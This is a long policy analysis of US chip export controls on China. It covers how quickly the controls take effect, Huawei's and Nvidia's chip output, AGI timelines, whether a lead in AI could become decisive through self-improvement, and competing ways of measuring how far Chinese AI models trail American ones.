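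The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the routes, its lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, and Chinese companies don't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and faster adoption gives China the advantage in its economy and armed forces. Huawei can also export its older chips, because American chips help meet demand inside China. The two versions differ in so many policies that they don't show how much of the American lead would come from chip controls.

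In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, attributed an American lead of about eight months to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. Tighter controls on chips and equipment could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold, but IFP expects this to add only "several months" to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven months, according to an American industry estimate. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years, but the extra compute would have to add at least nine months to reach that point, unless some other measure helped.

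On these figures, multiplying the compute advantage by ten has about the same effect as ending distillation. The two effects overlap somewhat, because a Chinese company short of chips has to train smaller models, which can learn less from a large American one. Distillation may also help explain why IFP's figure of eight months is so much shorter than the 20 months that Amodei's efficiency figure implies for a tenfold compute deficit.

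### What would make a lead decisive

A decisive lead is a technological lead that lets its holder gain a position its rivals can't reverse, even after they master the same technology. The usual term for that position is a "decisive strategic advantage", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. A temporary lead leaves its holder with no such position once a rival catches up. For example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear rival. A lead can also last without being decisive, as when one country stays a year ahead indefinitely and has better products and weapons but can't dictate terms.

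The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. Anthropic rejects this belief in its 2028 paper, warning that the word "race" can "give the false impression that there is a finish line". The paper describes an open-ended contest in which the quality of models matters most, but China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more widely.

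This is easier to believe than the idea of a finish line, but it gives less reason to single out 2028, unless early leads tend to grow or to have effects that later leads can't reverse. Anthropic believes they do. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models then help with the next round of research. The company also expects a clear lead to attract allies, whose support would strengthen that lead and let democracies set the rules for AI. The political claim is harder to test, since rules and alliances can change once a rival catches up.

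It is also unclear how large a lead would be decisive. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but his company hopes to secure a lead of only 12 to 24 months.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) generalizes the objection. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose systems are only slightly behind. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no single step that gives a decisive advantage. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country seeking dominance would have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. A lead large enough for that may be very hard to gain.

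Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics should count for so little. Some of the best figures supporting this objection come from Chhabra's testimony. He told the senators that China's manufacturing and defense industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large, and that China was "potentially far better positioned" to exploit powerful AI. He meant this as a warning to rebuild American industry, but it also implies that a modest lead in models might not outweigh China's industrial capacity.

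### How self-improvement could widen a six-month lead

The case for a decisive lead depends on the lead growing. In *The three main doctrines*, even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI does the research, because the developer with the better system then improves faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this follows from acceleration alone. Two developers follow the same path, six months apart, and a score measures their models' ability. In the constant case, each developer's score rises 5 points every six months. In the accelerating case, each six-month gain is twice the previous one, because better models do more of the research.

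| Month | Constant: leader | Constant: follower | Difference | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 6 | 105 | 100 | 5 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| 18 | 115 | 110 | 5 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| 24 | 120 | 115 | 5 | 250 | 170 | 80 |

With constant progress, the difference stays at 5 points. With accelerating progress, it grows sixteenfold in two years, although the follower is never more than six months behind. If progress then stopped at 250 points, the follower would reach that level in month 30 and the difference would vanish. For acceleration to give the leader a longer-lasting advantage, the leader would have to use its large lead during those months to gain something permanent, or the follower would have to accelerate more slowly.

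A shortage of chips could slow the follower down. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reasons that once AI can build its successors without people, the pace of development will depend on the compute available and how efficiently developers use it. Suppose the follower in the example has so few chips that each step takes 12 months instead of six. By month 24 it has reached only 110, against the leader's 250, and has fallen from six months behind to 18. This is the strongest link between short timelines and export controls, because a shortage of chips at the start of such a process would put the follower further behind with every step.

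It is uncertain whether anything like this is happening. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. A month earlier, IFP had noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend, though one model's score is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead.

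### Copying, theft and other limits on a growing lead

A follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) mathematically models how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival caught up. In its main calculation, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from what spreads from the leader and the rest from its own research. If that is even roughly right, stopping the spread of methods could matter more than slowing the follower's own work. In the invented example, if copying cut the follower's delay from six months to three, the leader's advantage in month 24 would shrink from 80 points to about 47, which is still much larger than at the start.

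Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes copying as part of a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". According to the post, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. In the meantime, it plans to smuggle chips and copy American advances to keep the gap at a manageable one or two years instead of four or five. On this account, China is prepared to accept a lead about as large as the one Anthropic calls commanding.

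Stealing a model's weights, the danger Aschenbrenner stressed, would be faster than copying because it would bring the follower level with the leader at once. IFP warns that theft could quickly erase the American lead, so it lists protecting the weights alongside chip controls. The controls would still have some value after a theft, because a country short of chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model.

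Diminishing returns could also prevent the lead from growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and uses it to measure how many further improvements each improvement in AI leads to. Progress compounds if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. At 0.8, for example, one improvement leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, counting itself, before the process dies out, so the leader gets a useful boost but not runaway growth.

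In this model, advances also pass between developers, which complicates the idea of one leader pulling away. If two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and pass on another 0.3 to each other (again, invented numbers), the combined figure is 1.1, so their progress sustains itself although neither's would alone. The leader then can't cut off its rival without slowing itself down. But if the exchange were among American companies, they could accelerate together and still shut China out.

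IFP considers it possible that fully automating AI research would only maintain the current rate of progress. Developers might run short of data, or find that skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, doesn't carry over to messier work. In that case the future would look more like the constant half of the table, and a six-month lead would be worth about as much in 2030 as it is now.

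Even a large and growing lead in models takes time to turn into power. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. In its 2028 paper, however, it claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability for targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms in "weeks, not years". This seems right for hacking, which needs little besides software and computers. But a drone swarm also needs drones, and China's factories matter more for that than a few months' lead in models.

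### A lead as time for safety

The last premise also has a weaker form, which requires much less than dominance. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. Without a lead, he thought, it would have to choose between rushing and letting China overtake it. He preferred export controls to racing faster, because holding China back widens the gap without reducing the time available for caution at home.

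In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. More security fixes went into the Firefox browser that month than in all of 2025. IFP estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to deploy a model of the same ability widely by the end of the year. The eight-month lead wasn't decisive, but it gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before others could find them as easily.

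The figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* also support this weaker claim. In its model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because it has less to copy as it closes the gap. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. China's shortage of chips therefore accounts for more than half the time the United States could stop before China caught up. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they give a clearer reason for chip controls than a hope of permanent superiority does.

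The two benefits in the last premise conflict, however. A leader that uses its advantage to proceed cautiously gives up some of the acceleration that might have made the advantage permanent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still asks the United States not to loosen export controls. He continues to insist that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he now wants to restrain the process that his 2025 essay presented as the route to a durable advantage. His case for the controls therefore now depends more on using the lead to gain time. If American companies don't slow down, the extra months add little safety, and the argument has to rely on the claim that the lead will last.

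## How long chip controls take to work, and how long China needs to replace American chips

The denial argument holds only if AGI arrives after the controls have taken effect and before China can do without American chips.

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim argued that chip policy fails whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If AI took off quickly, governments would already be too late, because factories and power stations take so long to build that new policies on them would change little before 2028. If AI instead added only 1 to 5 percent a year to economic growth by 2030, he expected it to spread everywhere long before the extra growth gave any country a decisive advantage. The gains would then go to whoever used AI most, wherever the chips came from.

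Erich Grunewald, who has researched chip manufacturing in China, replied that a ban on finished chips affects AI systems within a year or two, while a ban on chipmaking equipment takes several years because it has to reduce the supply of chips first. Manheim accepted this distinction and now thought that export controls on chips probably do matter, though policies on where to produce chips still don't. But he pointed out that an equipment control that has no effect until 2030 doesn't help people who expect AGI in 2029 or 2030, since they expect the decisive events to be under way by then.

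Another participant, who works on chip export policy, disputed the claim that chips matter little if AI advances slowly. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries had equally good models.

### How quickly a control reaches Chinese models

Grunewald estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to procure and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A ban on sales would therefore start to affect new models after 12 to 30 months. It would affect a company's ability to run existing models sooner, because new chips can be used for that as soon as they are installed.

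Satellite images of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provide a rough check on the installation time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site's construction, allows three months to fill a completed building with servers, but puts the average time from starting a building's shell to running it near full capacity at about two years. Grunewald's figure of 6 to 12 months seems about right for a company with a building nearly ready, while a company that has just broken ground won't be affected by the lack of chips for another year or more.

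Once a ban takes hold, its effect grows quickly, because most of the world's AI computing capacity comes from new chips. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about 70 percent of it. After a year without buying or making any chips, a country would have 30 percent of the capacity it would have had by keeping pace, and after two years, 9 percent. No real control is that complete, but this growth is why a large existing stock of chips protects a country only briefly.

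Stockpiling can lengthen the delay. Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restrictions on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The control would therefore take about two years to have its full effect, which fits Grunewald's guess that the delay for memory falls between those for chips and equipment.

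Equipment controls take longer to work because chips take months to make. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If installing the chips takes another 6 to 12 months and developing a model takes 6 to 18, a machine that starts work today contributes to a new model after 20 to 38 months. That doesn't include the time the factory needs to order the machine, install it and get it working properly.

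Grunewald's example is the 2019 ban on selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, which was clearly limiting SMIC by 2023. The delay may be shorter when a control takes effect while a factory is expanding. In December 2024, about two years after the first big package of equipment controls, Gregory Allen of CSIS judged that those controls had held SMIC's output of 7-nanometer wafers to the low tens of thousands a month, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes. SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands a month.

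### AGI in 2027, 2029 or 2035

Suppose Washington had imposed controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment in January 2025 and enforced them well. On Grunewald's figures, the chip controls would begin to affect new Chinese models between January 2026 and July 2027, and the equipment controls would begin to affect them in about 2030.

| AGI arrives in | Control on finished chips | Control on chipmaking equipment |
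|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Works just in time, or just too late | Too late |
| 2029 | Has limited new models for at least 18 months | May have cut chip output, with little effect yet on models |
| 2035 | Matters only if Chinese chips are still scarce or much worse | Has limited models for about five years, and largely decides how good Chinese chips are |

If AGI arrives in 2027, the chip control might not stop a Chinese company from training a comparable model, but could still leave it with too few chips to run many copies. If AGI arrives in 2029, nearly all of the effect would come from the chip control. Manheim added that the relevant date is when AI progress takes off, which could be well before its full consequences. If progress takes off in 2027 or 2028, a chip control from January 2025 will probably have taken effect, but one from December 2026 may not have. The later control would begin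 to affect new models between December 2027 and June 2029, while an equipment control from December 2026 would not affect them until the end of 2031.

The 2035 case is the hardest to judge because it depends on whether China can build its own lithography machines. Manheim expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production by then. Grunewald doubted it, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. He expected China to lack extreme ultraviolet machines for at least five more years and perhaps well into the 2030s. A contributor to the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, commenting on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030.

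### The claim that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

The worked example treats China's progress in chipmaking as independent of American policy. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the controls speed it up. He argues that refusing to sell China chips sows "the seeds for competition" in an industry the United States dominates. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term." The International Center for Law & Economics quoted both men in its 2025 brief and presented their view as the main alternative to Amodei's.

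Export controls could plausibly help Huawei improve its chips. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gets revenue to spend on better chips and a demanding customer to find their faults. The investor Nat Friedman asks whether sanctions simply push Chinese engineers to write software that gets more out of each chip. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that this takes up time the engineers could have spent on other work.

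Patel and Amodei disagree mostly about the condition Patel introduces with "unless." Suppose, with invented dates, that China would match American chips in 2040 if it could buy them freely, and in 2034 if it couldn't. If AGI arrives in 2029, those six years make no difference to who has the compute for it. If AGI arrives in 2035, the controls will have ended the shortage that Washington wanted to create. CSIS maintains that the controls are about AI and not primarily about semiconductors, and on that view a stronger Chinese chip industry is an acceptable result. But it is acceptable only if the AI in question arrives before China can match American chips.

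### How many chips China can make

By late 2026 China was still far from replacing American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the computing power of its output would be about 25 times that of Huawei's. Epoch measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

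| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4 percent of 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | About 1 percent |
| 2028, with ten times as much again from smuggling | About 11 million | About 11 percent |
| 2030, with very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

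Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. It includes the case to show that even that much smuggling wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI compute production, so adding China's other chip designers would raise the 2026 figure only to about 5 percent.

Memory now limits Huawei's chip production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified it as the bottleneck in September 2025. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that is better suited to processing a model's input than to generating its output. The rest depend on the old stockpile or on smuggled memory.

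China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter almost as much as the shortage of memory. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei's latest chips do about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, but in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) still thought the company unlikely to catch up by 2030.

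These percentages measure whether China can keep pace. Its outlook is better if it only needs enough chips for a particular purpose. In the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's in 2026. If the compute American companies bought in 2026 is enough to build AGI, China could be making chips on roughly that scale four or five years later, even while falling further behind in relative terms.

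Huawei's data center at Horinger shows the present gap more concretely. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use. From that and Huawei's sales, they estimated that the buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, yet it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about an eighth at the top of the range.

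Horinger is also weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it looks. Nearly all its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, but Epoch AI expects it to reach Horinger only when a building due in early 2028 opens.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek's experience lends more support to Thompson and Patel. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help it train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a successful run, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, a Financial Times report from that August. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, adapted to Huawei's hardware. Huawei said its chips had done some of the training, according to The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model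 tailored for Huawei chips* (2026). How much this shows about Huawei's chips depends on whether they handled the first and longest stage of training, which usually demands far more of the chips and the links between them than later adjustments do.

The evidence is firmer for running models. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as production code. The system already handles large-scale traffic. Half of its answers begin within 0.28 seconds when inputs average about 98,000 tokens, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a Chinese news report.

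In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek can't buy the compute it wants and Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027, and they consider the software already mature. Epoch AI thinks the software is years behind Nvidia's, but it describes the same feedback between laboratory and chipmaker and agrees that export controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. The controls have probably improved Huawei's products through this feedback.

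China is still short of AI chips, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that only a lack of compute was keeping China's best laboratories from catching up with their American peers, according to a transcript reported in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Good software helps DeepSeek use the Ascend chips it can get, but it doesn't help SMIC or CXMT produce more of them.

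### Whether Beijing would do this anyway

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls of October 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, gave chips priority. But Grunewald pointed out that SMEE, a company founded to build Chinese lithography machines, still had almost no market share after 23 years, so ambition alone hasn't been enough. 凤凰网 dates the awakening of Chinese technology companies to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. That listing came before the AI chip controls, but it was also an American restriction, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had left Huawei alone.

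August 2025 is a better test, because Washington was then allowing sales of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that Beijing responded by demanding that Chinese technology companies justify their orders, to steer them toward Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon. This is good evidence that the government would pursue self-sufficiency even if American chips were available.

Chinese AI companies are less keen than Beijing to replace American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, whenever they can get them. Without American controls, Beijing would have to force these companies to accept worse chips, which would slow them down, so the controls do some of Beijing's work for it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes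 that China seemingly introduced its own chips faster as the controls tightened. That fits Thompson's claim, but demand for AI was growing rapidly in the same years and would have had a similar effect.

How much the extra customers help Huawei also depends on whether it can supply them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company postponed sales abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. Huawei would then sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia returned to China, so for now the extra buyers created by the controls can't be adding much to its output.

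The controls may be helping CXMT more. Since the December 2024 restrictions cut Huawei off from Samsung's memory, Huawei has had almost no alternative to Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT's monthly capacity for high-bandwidth memory rises from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Some of that growth is probably a response to the ban. Even with all of it, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's, so the controls would defeat their own purpose before 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production far more than this.

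### Thompson's plan to control the machines and sell the chips

Thompson would strengthen export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips and abandon those on the chips themselves. He reasons that SMIC is unlikely to progress much further until a Chinese supplier develops extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the United States could keep China's factories behind while American companies kept their Chinese customers.

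He also gives a reason unrelated to AGI. A war over Taiwan would probably destroy much of TSMC's production. China would suffer from this along with everyone else if it could buy TSMC's chips, but it has less to lose if it can't. The International Center for Law & Economics also lists a greater risk of war among the possible harms of the controls.

Thompson's plan would drop the controls on chips and keep those on chipmaking equipment. If AGI arrives by 2029, only the chip controls would work in time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If AGI arrives in 2035, the plan looks much better, because equipment controls would have had years to work and Chinese developers would have had less reason to help Huawei improve. Beijing's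 conduct over the H20 weakens that case somewhat, because it suggests that China might buy the chips it needed most and keep subsidizing replacements for the rest.

The plan would also require new controls, because existing ones leave out some of the machines that matter most for the 2030s. Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's older technology by stacking layers of circuits. It began with phone chips in 2026 and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Stacking requires bonding the layers very precisely, and Epoch AI found that the export controls don't cover most of the machines needed for this. Besi, a leading maker of one type of bonding machine, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

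Huawei may struggle to stack more than two layers, because other tools it would need for three or more are already under export controls. If Washington restricted the bonding machines now, and the delay were as long as Grunewald expects for equipment, the restriction would not affect Chinese AI models until the end of 2031. That is soon enough to hinder the stacked Ascend chips, but later than nearly every date that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have given for AGI.

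## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Nvidia makes better AI chips than Huawei and far more of them, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. People cite this small gap both for and against export controls, and they use "gap" for three different quantities.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the model scored about 5 points below the best American model then available on Epoch AI's index of model ability. American models had first beaten Kimi K3's score in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind. "The model gap" usually means this delay rather than the difference in scores. Neither figure measures how much work each country's models can do at once, which depends mostly on how many chips the country has.

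By most estimates, American companies have six to ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, though Chinese models that are cheap to run make up for a little of the gap. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). But Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights, so American companies can run these models too, and on better chips.

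### Gaps stated as percentages

Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford had published a lower figure in April. These figures probably come from different tests, because as a single series they would mean that the gap tripled in the spring and then shrank again.

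A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 on Epoch AI's index is 3 percent below the 162.5 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the index has no natural zero, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving one older model 130 points and another 150. If it subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 8 percent. Easy tests also shrink the percentage gap. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, so a harder test might have shown a larger difference.

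### Converting index points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason in steps. At that rate, a 7-point gap equals a lag of six months.

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the highest-scoring American model, Claude Fable 5, is 5.15 points ahead of the highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3. At a gain of 14 points a year, that gap equals about 4.4 months.

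Epoch AI also measures the gap more directly, without a trend line. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, counting scores within 1 point as equal. For Kimi K3, that date is March 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3 came out 133 days later, which is also 4.4 months. The close match is partly luck, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K3's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which by itself allows a gap of two to nearly seven months.

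Using the direct method, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. The measured gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company sets a new national record, then drops. With the September 2026 scores, the method gives a gap of just over seven months on July 15 and 4.4 months on July 16. Headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 came out, therefore describe the gap at a low point.

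The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI's trend puts the best American score at about 168 in mid-November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that trend. Unless a newer Chinese model has improved on Kimi K3, the gap was then at least 10.7 points, or about nine months.

A delay measured in months also depends on how fast American models are improving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he writes that "the months are denser now". In May 2024 the delay was 14 months, yet DeepSeek's best model scored only about 3 points less than the best American one. American scores had hardly risen in the year after GPT-4, so a small difference in ability amounted to a long delay. In July 2026 the delay was only 4.4 months, but the difference was 5 points. By this measure, Chinese models were further behind in ability than in 2024, even though they were taking much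 less time to catch up.

Converting an average gap from points to months can also mislead. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the best models with published weights, most of them Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months.

### CAISI's tests and the developers' own

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI scores models by assuming that the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, then finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. Each additional 200 points on its ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds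 were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them weren't public, so developers had little chance to train their models on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5 on both, scoring 46 percent against 79 on a set of abstract puzzles and 44 against 78 on translating programs into other programming languages. On a well-known public test of scientific knowledge, it scored 90 percent against 96. The choice of tests thus accounts for the difference of about six months between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's.

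CAISI is part of the US government, which could have reasons to play down Chinese models, but other evidence supports its figure. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the two models also score within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. The UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat smaller gap, according to NDTV. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had estimated a gap of six to ten months.

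An overall figure hides large differences between skills. On the ranking site Arena, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest leading models on hacking tasks. People who care about different skills could therefore reasonably disagree about whether China has caught up.

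| Estimate | Chinese models | Gap | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best on each day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Date when American models passed the same index score |
| Caixin Global on Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | Best available | 2.7 percent | Difference in scores, not in time |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Statistical model of results on public and private tests |
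| NDTV on the UK institute, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Comparison with earlier closed models |
| Calculation from Epoch AI scores, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 points, or 4.4 months | Trend of 14 points a year, and date matching |

### Figures from executives and officials

Most of the figures cited in political debate come without a stated method. Amodei did at least specify what he was comparing when he wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of "a matter of months" in January 2026. Anthropic said in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months ahead" and called such estimates uncertain. These figures are compatible with the measured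 ones but add little to them.

Jensen Huang's best-known figure for the gap between Chinese and American AI is "nanoseconds", from November 2025, which he can't have meant literally and which can't be tested. That month, *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the AI industry was discussing whether China was already pulling ahead. In Epoch AI's data, the leading model has been American every day since 2023.

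Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories talk more about access to chips than about how many months behind they are. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight, because a company gains little by telling investors that it is short of an essential input. But an executive who wants Beijing to permit purchases of Nvidia chips also has a reason to stress how much they help.

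### What distorts the estimates

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies sometimes hold back their best ones. In spring 2026 a forum commenter, in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February on one index. The commenter added that Anthropic already had Claude Mythos internally in February, and that counting it would raise the gap to about six months. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models as well, though the commenter guessed that Moonshot had finished Kimi K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. The gap also depends on the index used, and on Epoch AI's scores Kimi K2.6 was five months behind even without counting Mythos.

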